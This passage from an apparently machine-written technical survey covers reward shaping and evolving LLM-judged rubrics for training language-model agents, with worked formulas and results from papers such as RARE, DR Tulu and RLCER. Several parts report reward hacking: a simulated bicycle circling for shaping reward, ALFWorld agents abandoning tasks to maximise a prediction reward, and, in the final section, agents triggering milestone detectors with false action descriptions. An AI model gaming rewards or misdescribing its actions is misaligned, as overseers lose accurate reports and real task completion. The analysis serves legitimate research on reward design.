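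MiRA's critic starts with successful rollouts that two other agents produced while attempting 1,237 tasks, so it can estimate progress on a task before the current agent has ever completed it. The policy also starts from imitation, which already lets it solve 30.9% of the test tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent can't reach even the first subgoal, the extra reward gives it no guidance and training again depends on the outcome alone.

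## Does changing the reward during training change what the agent ends up learning?

An extra reward can speed up learning but still leave the agent with the wrong behaviour, depending largely on the form of the reward. One form provably keeps the best policy the same, even if the designer revises the reward during training. With this form, however, all failed rollouts from the same start get equal returns, so GRPO loses the partial credit that makes milestones useful.

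### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, with an added reward for progress towards the goal. The agent learned to circle repeatedly and collect that reward instead of reaching the goal, according to Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

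An agent can collect reward by moving in circles if it earns a point for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle 10 metres across, it gets about 10 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so each lap earns about 10 points. If the agent also lost a point for every metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

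### Why a difference in potentials is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its return. Over a rollout that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

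$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. A sum like this, in which only the first and last terms remain, is called a telescoping sum.

In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer can remove the term by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on where the rollout starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

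The same argument works from any later state. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. With shaping, it becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The difference doesn't depend on the action, so the best action is still the best. This property is called policy invariance.

The theorem's converse also holds. No other extra reward that depends only on the current move is safe in every environment, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the task's own reward. Bahrpeyma points out that other extra rewards can still be safe when the designer knows more about the environment.

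A potential for milestones must depend on earlier states as well as the current one, because the same screen can appear before and after the agent reaches a milestone. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. The share of milestones reached is therefore a valid potential, as long as it drops to 0 when the rollout ends.

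### Why the potential must end at zero

Suppose there is no discount and the phone agent has reached the confirmation dialog, which has a potential of 0.9. The agent can confirm or stop. Confirming deletes the note 80% of the time, which earns a reward of 1, and otherwise crashes the app. Either outcome ends the rollout with a potential of 0.

| Choice | Task reward on average | With shaping, if stopping keeps the potential | With shaping, if every ending has potential 0 |
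|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stop at the dialog | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

If the agent keeps the dialog's potential when it stops, stopping becomes the best choice, even though it never completes the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a fix that sets the potential to zero at the last step of an episode, whichever state the agent is in. Confirming is then better than stopping by 0.8, as it was without shaping.

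*PhysEDA* (2026), a method for designing electronic circuits, shows that the condition is easy to miss. Its policy always starts from an empty layout, so the starting potential is the same for every attempt, but the final potential depends on the finished layout. The proof of invariance compares attempts that end in the same state, so it doesn't establish that the best layout remains the best. Different layouts can keep different amounts of extra reward.

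### Revising the potential during a rollout

Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), they take each state's potential at the moment the agent arrives there:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrives in s′. When the agent later leaves s′, the formula subtracts the same number it added on arrival, even if the designer has revised the potential since. The sum therefore still telescopes, to $-\Phi(s_0, t_0)$.

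A rollout with three states shows the difference. The agent starts on the home screen (potential 0.2), opens the notes app (potential 0.5), and then deletes the note, which ends the rollout (potential 0). The discount factor is 0.9. While the agent is in the notes app, the designer raises that state's potential to 0.8.

| Potential used for the notes app | Reward for opening the app | Reward for deleting the note | Discounted sum |
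|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on arrival and departure | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 on arrival, 0.8 on departure | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 on arrival, 0.5 on departure | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52 | −0.5 | +0.07 |
| 0.8 on arrival and departure | 0.52 | −0.8 | −0.20 |

The first row follows Devlin and Kudenko's rule. In the second, the designer applies the revised potential to both terms of the second move, which leaves a remainder of 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.27. Only rollouts that were in the notes app during the revision receive this remainder.

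A single remainder is just noise, but remainders can add up if the agent's own behaviour triggers the revisions. Suppose there is no discount and the app's potential falls by 0.1 after each visit. Under the second row's method, the agent loses 0.1 less than it gained on each visit, so it has a reason to keep leaving and returning to the app until the potential stops falling.

The last two rows matter for agents that learn from stored experience. If the designer recalculates only the arrival terms, the sum no longer telescopes. Bahrpeyma notes that it telescopes again if both terms of every move are recalculated with the same potential. The agent then faces a slightly different problem after each revision, however. Language-model agents can often avoid the issue because they usually finish a group of rollouts before an update. If the potential changes only between groups, the original theorem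 applies to each rollout.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that kept changing throughout training. An agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time it entered a square, the square got a new random potential between 0 and 50. A second version drew the potential between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route. This contradicted an earlier view that an agent can't settle on a policy until its reward function stops changing.

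### What invariance doesn't promise

In the maze, agents with random potentials took longer to learn than agents without shaping. The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long the agent takes to find it, and a poor potential can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. If training stops early, the agent may have learned a worse policy than it would have without the extra reward.

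Many classical agents keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return after each action. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping with a fixed potential produces the same updates as starting the table with the potentials already in it. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no starting table can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because the table is filled in before later revisions are known.

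A potential that ranks the states correctly may still not help much. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit also depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, since these determine whether the shaping rewards can guide exploration. Adding the same constant to every state's potential can make the shaping more effective without changing the states' ranking.

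Changing the potential also changes the values the agent is trying to estimate. If the notes app's potential rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the correct shaped value of every action in the app immediately falls by 0.3. A table or neural network needs new updates to reflect the change, and the policy may act on outdated estimates in the meantime. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly a designer can revise the potential before this becomes a problem.

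When several agents learn together, shaping can change the final result. Devlin and Kudenko tested two agents in a game with several stable outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Without shaping, the pair learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Shaping with randomly changing potentials made them learn it more often. The shaping left the set of stable outcomes the same but changed how the agents explored, and therefore which outcome they settled on.

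### Why GRPO gains nothing from an invariant reward

In the earlier example, all eight rollouts failed, but two only opened the app and a third also found the note. Rewarding each milestone with 0.25 made their totals differ, so GRPO could learn from them.

If the same milestones are turned into a potential, with no discount and a potential of 0 at the start and end, the rollout that finds the note earns 0.5 on the way and loses 0.5 when it ends. The two that open the app each earn 0.25 and then lose it. All eight totals are 0, so every advantage is 0. Any other starting potential would shift all the totals by the same constant, which subtracting the group's mean would remove.

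An agent with Q-values can still benefit because it can update its estimates after each move, before the reward is taken back at the end. In Wiewiora's terms, the potential gives the agent better initial estimates. GRPO has no value estimates to initialize, and if it compares whole-rollout returns, it uses only each rollout's total reward.

Some algorithms calculate a separate return from each step onwards. Shaping then subtracts from each return the potential of the state where the step began. This can make credit less noisy when the agent succeeds, because the potential serves as a baseline for how well the rest of the rollout should go. But if the agent takes different actions from the same state in two rollouts and both fail, the returns from that state are still equal.

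*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) noted the same problem for tasks that reward only reaching a goal. If terminal states have zero potential, every rollout that misses the goal gets the same return. The paper therefore lets terminal states keep their potentials, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

Any method that gives failed rollouts different total rewards has to make this trade. ADMIRE lets a failed rollout keep its credit for the milestones it reached, so it can't be exactly invariant. MiRA also lets rollouts keep credit for their progress. Wang and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't apply to MiRA because the reward leaves out the discount factor and the critic that predicts success learns only from final outcomes. Qian and colleagues call MileGPO's reward "a one-sided credit rule rather than policy-invariant potential shaping",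 because it ignores falls in the milestone potential. An agent could therefore earn credit twice by leaving a milestone and returning to it, as in the bicycle example, although MileGPO also scores each action by its distance from success.

Even without exact invariance, keeping milestone rewards small limits how much they can lower the agent's success rate. Suppose success earns 1 and the milestones together earn at most w. A policy with a lower success rate can have a higher expected total only by collecting more milestone reward, and it can collect at most w more. The policy with the highest expected total therefore has a success rate within w of the best possible. If w = 0.1, its success rate is at most 10 percentage points below the best possible. But this bound assumes that training maximises the expected total, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can break that assumption.

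### How a tiny reward can take over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, by the independent researcher Wang (2026), shows how badly this can go. Wang asked language-model agents on ALFWorld to predict what they would observe after each action, and rewarded them with 0.1 times the change in their prediction score. These extra rewards could raise or lower a rollout's total by at most 0.1, while completing the task added 10. By the argument above, an agent that maximised its expected total reward should lose no more than about two percentage points from its success rate.

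Success fell to nearly zero while prediction accuracy approached 100%, as the agents settled into predictable behaviour that didn't complete the task. The theorem doesn't apply to this reward because its "potential" scores the policy's own predictions instead of the state. However, Wang's experiments suggest that normalisation was the main cause of the collapse.

The GRPO implementation pooled the rewards of up to about 200 steps from four rollouts and divided by their standard deviation. When all four rollouts failed, the rewards differed mainly because of the prediction rewards and small penalties for invalid actions. As with small milestone rewards, the division enlarged these differences to full-sized advantages. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with 0% or 1% success. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the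 level of an agent without the extra reward.

All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the unmodified division collapsed. This is strong evidence that giving the prediction reward a small weight does not prevent collapse, but weaker evidence against milestone rewards. An agent can improve its predictions by avoiding surprises, whereas it has to do something to reach a milestone. Zheng and colleagues found that ADMIRE improved success, even though it also pools steps and divides by their standard deviation. This division enlarges small differences, which can help when they reflect real progress.

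Groups in which every rollout succeeds have the same problem. Suppose one of N successful rollouts loses a little reward, for example for zooming in on an image once more. *ViRA* (2026) calculates that this rollout gets an advantage of −√(N − 1), however large or small the deduction. With 12 rollouts, that is −3.32. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1, so GRPO can penalise a slightly wasteful success more than a failure.

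MileGPO uses another remedy. It calculates one normalised advantage with the milestone correction and one without it, then multiplies the difference by a separate weight. Because MileGPO applies this weight after normalisation, the weight can't cancel out, so the designer regains control over how much the milestones count.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

A designer who has no good potential can use what the agent has already learned. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to

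$$\Phi_n(s) = \eta\,V_n(s)$$

where $V_n(s)$ is the agent's estimate, after n updates, of the best return from state s, and η sets the scale. As the estimates improve, so does the potential.

This creates a loop, since the estimates determine the reward and the reward changes the estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that invariance in the original task doesn't automatically follow when the potential depends on the learner itself. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore prove separately that the method converges in a table of exact values. For positive η, each update multiplies the largest error by at most η + γ(1 + η). The errors shrink if this factor is below 1, which requires

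$$\eta < \frac{1 - \gamma}{1 + \gamma}$$

The potential then approaches η/(1 + η) times the true best value of each state. This limit depends only on the state, so it doesn't change the best policy.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof covers values of η only up to about 0.005. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall value was around 2, about 400 times that limit. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of the human level. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers picked the best of six values of η for each game, with five runs per value. The results suggest that the method is useful at values of η well above the proof's limit, though the guarantee doesn't apply there.

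The reason for the gain is also uncertain. For one simple learning rule, the paper proves that this shaping is equivalent to dividing the task reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same amount. With η = 2, the learning rate triples. The Atari agents used a more complicated rule, but part of their improvement may have come from larger updates rather than a more informative reward.

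The potential worked much better when the researchers calculated it from the current value network than from a copy that lags behind it, although they had expected the slower copy to be more stable. This result goes against the worry about moving targets.

### Fading the extra reward to zero

A designer can also use any extra reward early in training and withdraw it later. PIES, the method from *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), gradually reduces the weight of the shaping reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that this guarantees policy invariance by the end of training, because the agent is then learning from the task reward alone.

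The guarantee applies only once the milestone weight is zero, and the agent still needs enough training after that to unlearn any bad behavior. ADMIRE's weight never reaches zero, and would take about 458 epochs to fall to 1% of its starting value.

With GRPO, a smaller weight may also make no difference in groups where every rollout fails. Wang gradually reduced the weight on the prediction reward, and the agent collapsed when the weight had fallen only from 0.1 to about 0.068. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the reward while the agent was still improving. None of the interventions Wang tried helped an agent recover after it had collapsed, so removing the reward late may be useless.

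Even without a schedule, partial credit for failures loses influence as the agent improves, because fewer groups consist entirely of failures, but it keeps its full influence on tasks the agent still fails every time.

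## What happens when the checkpoints are criteria scored by a language model?

A program can check whether a note is gone, but not whether a film script is good. A script has to meet several requirements at once, and many different scripts could meet them equally well, so there is no single correct answer to compare it with. For open-ended tasks like this, designers often have a language model (the judge) score each output against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model to write video scripts. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used it to train an agent to search the web and write long research reports with citations.

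In DR Tulu, the rubric gives an output y the reward

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, J(c_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $J(c_k, y)$ is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on criterion k, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a report fully satisfies one of three criteria with weight 1, half satisfies another and misses the third. Its reward is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. If it also has a fault with a weight of −1, the reward falls to 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.

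### How a criterion differs from a milestone

Like a milestone, a criterion gives partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group of reports that are all poor. A criterion can also saturate once every report satisfies it.

However, criteria have no fixed order, so two reports with equal scores may have satisfied entirely different criteria. One advantage is that an outdated criterion doesn't block credit for the others, as an outdated milestone can in ADMIRE. The judge scores only the finished output, so a rubric doesn't show which part of the work earned the credit.

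The more serious difference is that a rubric has no success test at the end. A designer who suspects that a milestone is misleading can check whether the rollouts that reached it succeeded more often. That check isn't possible with a rubric, and the hit rate rises for a misleading criterion just as it does for a useful one. Training on a rubric alone also lacks the comparison of final outcomes that BEACON needed on ALFWorld.

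### How rubrics saturate

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation while training an 8-billion-parameter model on dialogue, maths, code and other prompts. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups, all eight answers got the same reward. The rubrics for these groups were usually too easy rather than too hard, since every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of them and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

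These figures count only groups in which every answer received the same overall score. A rubric with six criteria can still separate the answers by the sixth when the other five are saturated, so individual criteria probably saturate more often than overall scores do.

A trainer could discard groups with equal scores, as *DAPO* does. That makes sense when every answer is correct, but a saturated rubric shows only that the judge finds no difference between the scripts on the listed points. Some scripts may still be better than others, and someone can write a criterion for a difference that the list leaves out.

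### Writing new criteria from current outputs

DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, adds criteria throughout training. Before training starts, a language model searches the web for each question and uses the results to write criteria that stay in place permanently. The method then repeats these steps whenever the agent attempts the question:

1. The agent writes several reports.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, their search results and the existing criteria, and writes new ones. Some reward strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and others penalise faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate.
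3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports on the criteria.
4. The method drops any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Since yes-or-no scores vary most when half the reports pass, this ranking favours criteria of medium difficulty. The method drops saturated criteria and also those that no report satisfies, even if they describe something the agent should learn later.

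Over four benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the added criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained with the permanent criteria alone, the average on three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, although the gap was still widening as training continued. Rubric training also improves the agent without a stronger model as judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model the agent was trained from, both wrote and judged the criteria, the agent's average was 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models were used.

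### Replacing only saturated criteria

Adding criteria and keeping the most variable ones changes the whole rubric's balance, including the parts that still work. RARE, which Tian and colleagues published in October 2026, changes less. For each request, the model writes eight scripts, and Qwen3.7-Plus gives each one a whole-number score on every criterion. A criterion may be replaced only if all eight scripts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements, aimed at differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the replacements, and the model learns from the revised totals:

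$$\tilde r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in U} s'_{ij} + \sum_{j \notin U} s_{ij}}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here U is the set of replaced criteria, $s'_{ij}$ is script i's score on a replacement, $s_{ij}$ is its existing score on a criterion that stays, and $m_j$ is the maximum for criterion j. A replacement has the same maximum as the criterion it replaces, so the remaining criteria keep their scores and their share of the total.

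In one of the paper's examples, all eight scripts for a ghost story included everything requested. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script got full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Suppose the rubric has three criteria worth 2 points each, and both scripts earned 3 of the 4 points on the two criteria that weren't replaced. Before the replacement, each script has a reward of (2 + 3) / 6 = 0.83. Afterwards, the first script still has 0.83 and the second has (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5, so the model can learn from the difference.

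RARE keeps criteria on which every script scores badly, since these may describe requirements the model hasn't learned to meet. DR Tulu does the opposite with the criteria it adds.

### How long the new criteria stay useful

The main version of RARE replaced criteria 3,336 times, in about 31% of all groups. In 78.2% of cases, the eight scripts then got different scores on the new criteria. In most of the other cases, every script still got full marks, because RARE doesn't require new criteria to separate the scripts before adopting them. Even in the 78.2%, the group's other criteria may already have separated the scripts before the replacement.

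Some replacements soon saturated too. Tian and colleagues followed 846 new criteria that had lowered at least one script's score and were still in use when the same request came up again. This time, all eight scripts got full marks on 207 of them (24.5%). The model saw each request only twice, over two epochs of training, so the experiment can't show how quickly criteria would saturate over several rounds of revision.

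As with milestones, one perfect group is weak evidence of saturation, and the paper's own follow-up suggests that this matters. For 940 replacements, the researchers generated eight fresh scripts at the end of the first epoch and scored them on both the old and new criteria:

| Scripts | At least one script below full marks, old criteria | At least one script below full marks, new criteria |
|---|---|---|
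| Those that triggered the replacement | 0% | 73.2% |
| Fresh scripts, end of first epoch | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| Fresh scripts, end of training | 33.7% | 43.4% |

The model failed the new criteria more often, but the old ones were still quite useful for training. Some had seemed saturated only by luck, and RARE discarded criteria that would have taught the model something on the next visit. Waiting for two perfect groups before replacing a criterion would have avoided some of these losses, but with only two visits per request, it would also have prevented nearly all the replacements.

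### How much RARE improved the scripts

The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and 596 test requests for three types of video: 2D animation, 3D or stop-motion animation, and live action. GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures, such as causal logic and whether a shot could be filmed. Before training, the model averaged 63.7 out of 100. The table shows each method's averages over four training runs.

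| Rubric during training | Separate rubric for each request | One rubric for each video type |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 | 72.81 |
| Revised by RARE | 75.80 | 73.89 |
| Revised by an earlier method, as adapted | 70.37 | 71.61 |

Replacing saturated criteria raised the average by 3.82 points over fixed per-request rubrics, with gains of 3.55 to 4.02 points for every video type. The gain over the better of the two fixed baselines was 2.99 points. The revisions increased the number of calls to the judge and the criteria-writing model by only 7.8%.

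Replacement criteria produced the largest gain when they described a flaw and gave full marks for its absence. These criteria produced the 3.82-point gain, compared with 1.98 points for criteria that describe a desired quality and 2.65 for a mixture. Flaw-based criteria also separated the scripts most often and saturated again least often. Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a flaw gives the model a specific problem to fix but leaves it free to choose how.

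GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly. Two further comparisons reduce this concern. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the training, also preferred RARE's scripts to those from fixed rubrics for every video type. Five PhD students then compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them, with three ratings per pair. RARE won 38 pairs, fixed rubrics won 13, and the other nine were tied or unresolved. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. However, the raters were computer scientists, not screenwriters, and the scripts came from one training run of each method.

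The gains elsewhere were smaller. On a general writing benchmark with a ten-point scale, the average was 8.34 with RARE and 8.26 with fixed rubrics. On a broader text benchmark with a five-point scale, the averages were 4.26 and 4.15. Both comparisons used a single run.

### Does revision itself help?

RARE's main comparison measures the total effect of many small revisions. To isolate the effect of one revision, Tian and colleagues trained two branches from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and random state. One branch kept its rubric for 20 steps, while the other used a revised version. The revised branch led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20, when it was ahead for all three video types.

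The runs in each pair differ only in the revision, a control that ADMIRE's evidence lacks. But the test covered only the shared rubric for a video type, which RARE revises just five times during training, and not the replacement of saturated criteria for each request. It also had only three pairs of runs, and if the revision had no effect, the revised branch would win all three by chance one time in eight.

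Revision can also lower scores, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows. Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to scripts, and it scored 1.61 points below fixed rubrics. Their adaptation of Meta Policy Optimization, which periodically merges suggested improvements into a shared rubric, scored 1.20 below. It revised its rubric exactly as often as RARE's shared version, which gained 1.08 points, so the outcome depends on what changes in the rubric.

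One plausible explanation is that the adapted DR Tulu method kept every original criterion and added up to five highly variable ones, so the additions could outweigh original criteria that were still useful. RARE's rule prevents this. The experiments didn't test that explanation directly, though, and RARE's developers adapted and ran both competing methods. DR Tulu's method was also at a disadvantage here, because scripts offer no new facts for a search to uncover and two visits per request leave little time for its criteria to develop. The added criteria did help on research reports, where DR Tulu's developers tested the method.

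### Testing criteria against correct answers

A criterion can separate outputs without measuring anything that matters. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and four are correct:

| Criterion | Solutions that satisfy it | Correct ones among them | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a final answer | 8 | 4 | 0 | undefined |
| Checks the result | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
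| Numbers its steps | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses a formula | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A rule based only on variation removes the first criterion but treats the other three the same, although one is irrelevant and one rewards a bad habit. The problem may get worse as the model improves. Scores on useful criteria stop varying as the model learns to satisfy them, while matters of taste, such as numbering steps, keep varying until a criterion rewards them. A method that keeps searching for variation could then train the model on one arbitrary preference after another.

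*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) added the missing test. Its method, RLCER, trains a model on maths problems with known answers and uses criteria to score the model's reasoning. A criterion counts only if its scores vary and have a correlation above 0.2 with correctness, so only "checks the result" would count in the example. The model being trained also writes the criteria, and it is rewarded for the share of them that count. A separate, frozen model judges whether a solution satisfies them.

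A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and the criteria add between 0 and 1. A wrong solution therefore earns at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, so a wrong solution always scores lower than a correct one, even if its reasoning gets full marks.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, RLCER scored 1.3 points higher than training on correctness alone with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter one. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for writing criteria that pass, the correlation between criteria and correctness stayed flat instead of rising, the model satisfied the criteria more easily, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the full method.

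Another test rewarded only the reasoning, not the answer. Accuracy still rose, while random scores produced no improvement. But the correct answers determined which criteria counted, so the test doesn't show that a rubric can work without correct answers.

The correlation test has its own limits. With eight solutions, four of them correct, an irrelevant criterion that four solutions satisfy has a 24% chance of passing by luck. If every solution is wrong, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can pass, so RLCER gives no extra help on problems the model never solves. Most importantly, the test can't be used for the tasks that depend most on rubrics, such as writing a film script, because they have no correct answer for a criterion to correlate with.

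### Other checks on the criteria

Three other methods from 2026 replace the correct answer with something else. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares new criteria with existing ones. It trains two versions of one model together, one to answer medical questions and one to write criteria. The second version earns rewards for criteria that separate the answers, cover different aspects, resemble a rubric prepared in advance, and help the model revise its answers to score better on that rubric.

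Ding and colleagues also tried a version without access to the prepared rubric. The table shows the share of available points that a 4-billion-parameter model earned on two medical benchmarks. It was trained on questions from HealthBench but not from RaR-Medicine.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting point) | 23.8% | 45.7% |
| Fixed prepared rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% |
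| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% |
| EvoRubrics without the prepared rubric | 34.0% | 41.7% |

Without the outside reference, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench but ended below its starting point on RaR-Medicine. This drop is consistent with the writer drifting towards criteria that separate answers without reflecting general quality. But fixed rubrics produced nearly the same drop, so some of it may come from specialising in HealthBench. Each experiment was also run only once.

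When the scores are equal, RACE, the method Chen and colleagues developed, first checks how similar the eight answers are. If their wording and meaning are nearly the same, there may be no difference to find, and RACE skips the group. If the answers differ but their scores don't, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the criteria writer, which is the same model that writes the answers. The model is rewarded for new criteria that widen the score gap between those two answers while keeping the same one ahead.

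RACE switches to training the writer when saturation persists and switches back when the criteria stop improving. Replacing this rule with fixed 50-step phases lowered the average on eight benchmarks from 73.0 to 71.3, which supports revising a rubric in response to saturation rather than on a schedule. But saturation remained common, and equal scores were about as frequent late in training as at the start.

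The check on RACE's criteria is weaker than a comparison with correct answers, because the old rubric decides which of the two answers is better. RACE selected the pair because that same rubric had barely distinguished between the answers in the group. In about 5% of the stored pairs, the two scores were almost equal, so the writer was learning to justify a nearly arbitrary ranking.

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has no outside reference either. Two frozen copies of the starting model write and judge the criteria. For each question, SERPO stores answers that it has ranked as good, normal or bad, and it rates criteria higher when their scores vary and follow that ranking. SERPO deletes a criterion only after it has been among the weakest for three rounds in a row, so it is less likely than RARE to lose a useful criterion because of one unusual group.

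The ranking comes from the current rubric, so a new criterion passes if it agrees with the existing ones. If they all reward long answers, another that rewards long answers will pass. The method still improved answers by an independent standard. When GPT-5.1 graded a 4-billion-parameter model using HealthBench's official criteria, the model scored 32.3 points before training, 43.5 after training with a fixed rubric and 49.8 with an evolving one. Answers were 2.3 times their original length with the fixed rubric and 1.4 times with the full method, so the gain from revision didn't come from longer answers.

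Keeping the evaluators frozen was important. The score fell to 43.2 when Wang and colleagues trained the judge as well, and to 43.8 when they trained the criteria writer. EvoRubrics and RACE train the criteria writer but keep the judge frozen.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | What guides the choice of criteria | Independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | Variation in scores | Permanent criteria based on web searches |
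| RARE | GPT-5.4 | Differences that the remaining criteria miss | None for the replacements |
| RLCER | The model in training | Variation and correlation with correctness | Correct answers |
| EvoRubrics | A second trained version of the model | Variation, breadth and usefulness for revision | A prepared rubric |
| RACE | The model in training | A wider gap between two stored answers | None |
| SERPO | A frozen copy of the starting model | Variation and agreement with a stored ranking | None |

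Results for the same method change with who reports them, so the published scores don't show which check works best. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, RLCER averaged 68.6, below the 71.0 of a method with fixed rubrics. But the shared training prompts lacked the reference answers RLCER needs for its correlation test, and the baseline figures came from earlier reports. Ding and colleagues likewise tested OnlineRubrics, an earlier method that writes new criteria during training. On HealthBench Hard, it earned 8.0% of the available points with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.8% for fixed rubrics. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two were nearly equal, at 37.7% and 38.3%.

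## How can an agent exploit milestones, and does revising them help?

Training makes any behavior that earned reward more likely, whether or not it helped complete the task. An agent can therefore exploit milestones by triggering the detector without reaching the milestone, or by reaching real milestones without completing the task. If the milestones are drawn from its own rollouts, it can also influence which ones are rewarded after the next revision. The agent doesn't have to intend any of this, because training reinforces a loophole that the agent finds by chance.

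### Who describes the agent's actions?

ADMIRE's matcher compares each milestone with a description of the agent's action, so its 81.3% agreement with human labels measures only how well it matches sentences. The 500 test pairs contained 254 matches and 246 mismatches, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Zheng and colleagues also chose the similarity threshold that did best on these same pairs, which slightly inflates the figure. They don't report how many of the roughly 94 errors were false matches, which an agent could exploit, and how many were missed matches, which only reduce its reward.

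If a description is false, the matcher can register a hit for something that never happened. In an example from the paper's prompt for judging single steps, the description reads "Click the 'Add' button", but the tap lands on "delete". The single-step judge can catch this mistake because it also receives the screenshots, while the milestone matcher receives only the text.

It therefore matters who writes the descriptions, and the paper doesn't specify this. The agent is the most likely author. Zheng and colleagues prepared their models with a procedure from *ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which the model writes its reasoning, a plain-language summary of the action, and the executable action. The reward in that procedure depends on the format and the executable action, but not on whether the summary is true. However, the prompt for ADMIRE's own agent requires only a reason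 and an action, and Li, Lin and colleagues used a separate model to write the action histories in their training data. A separate model may have written ADMIRE's descriptions too.

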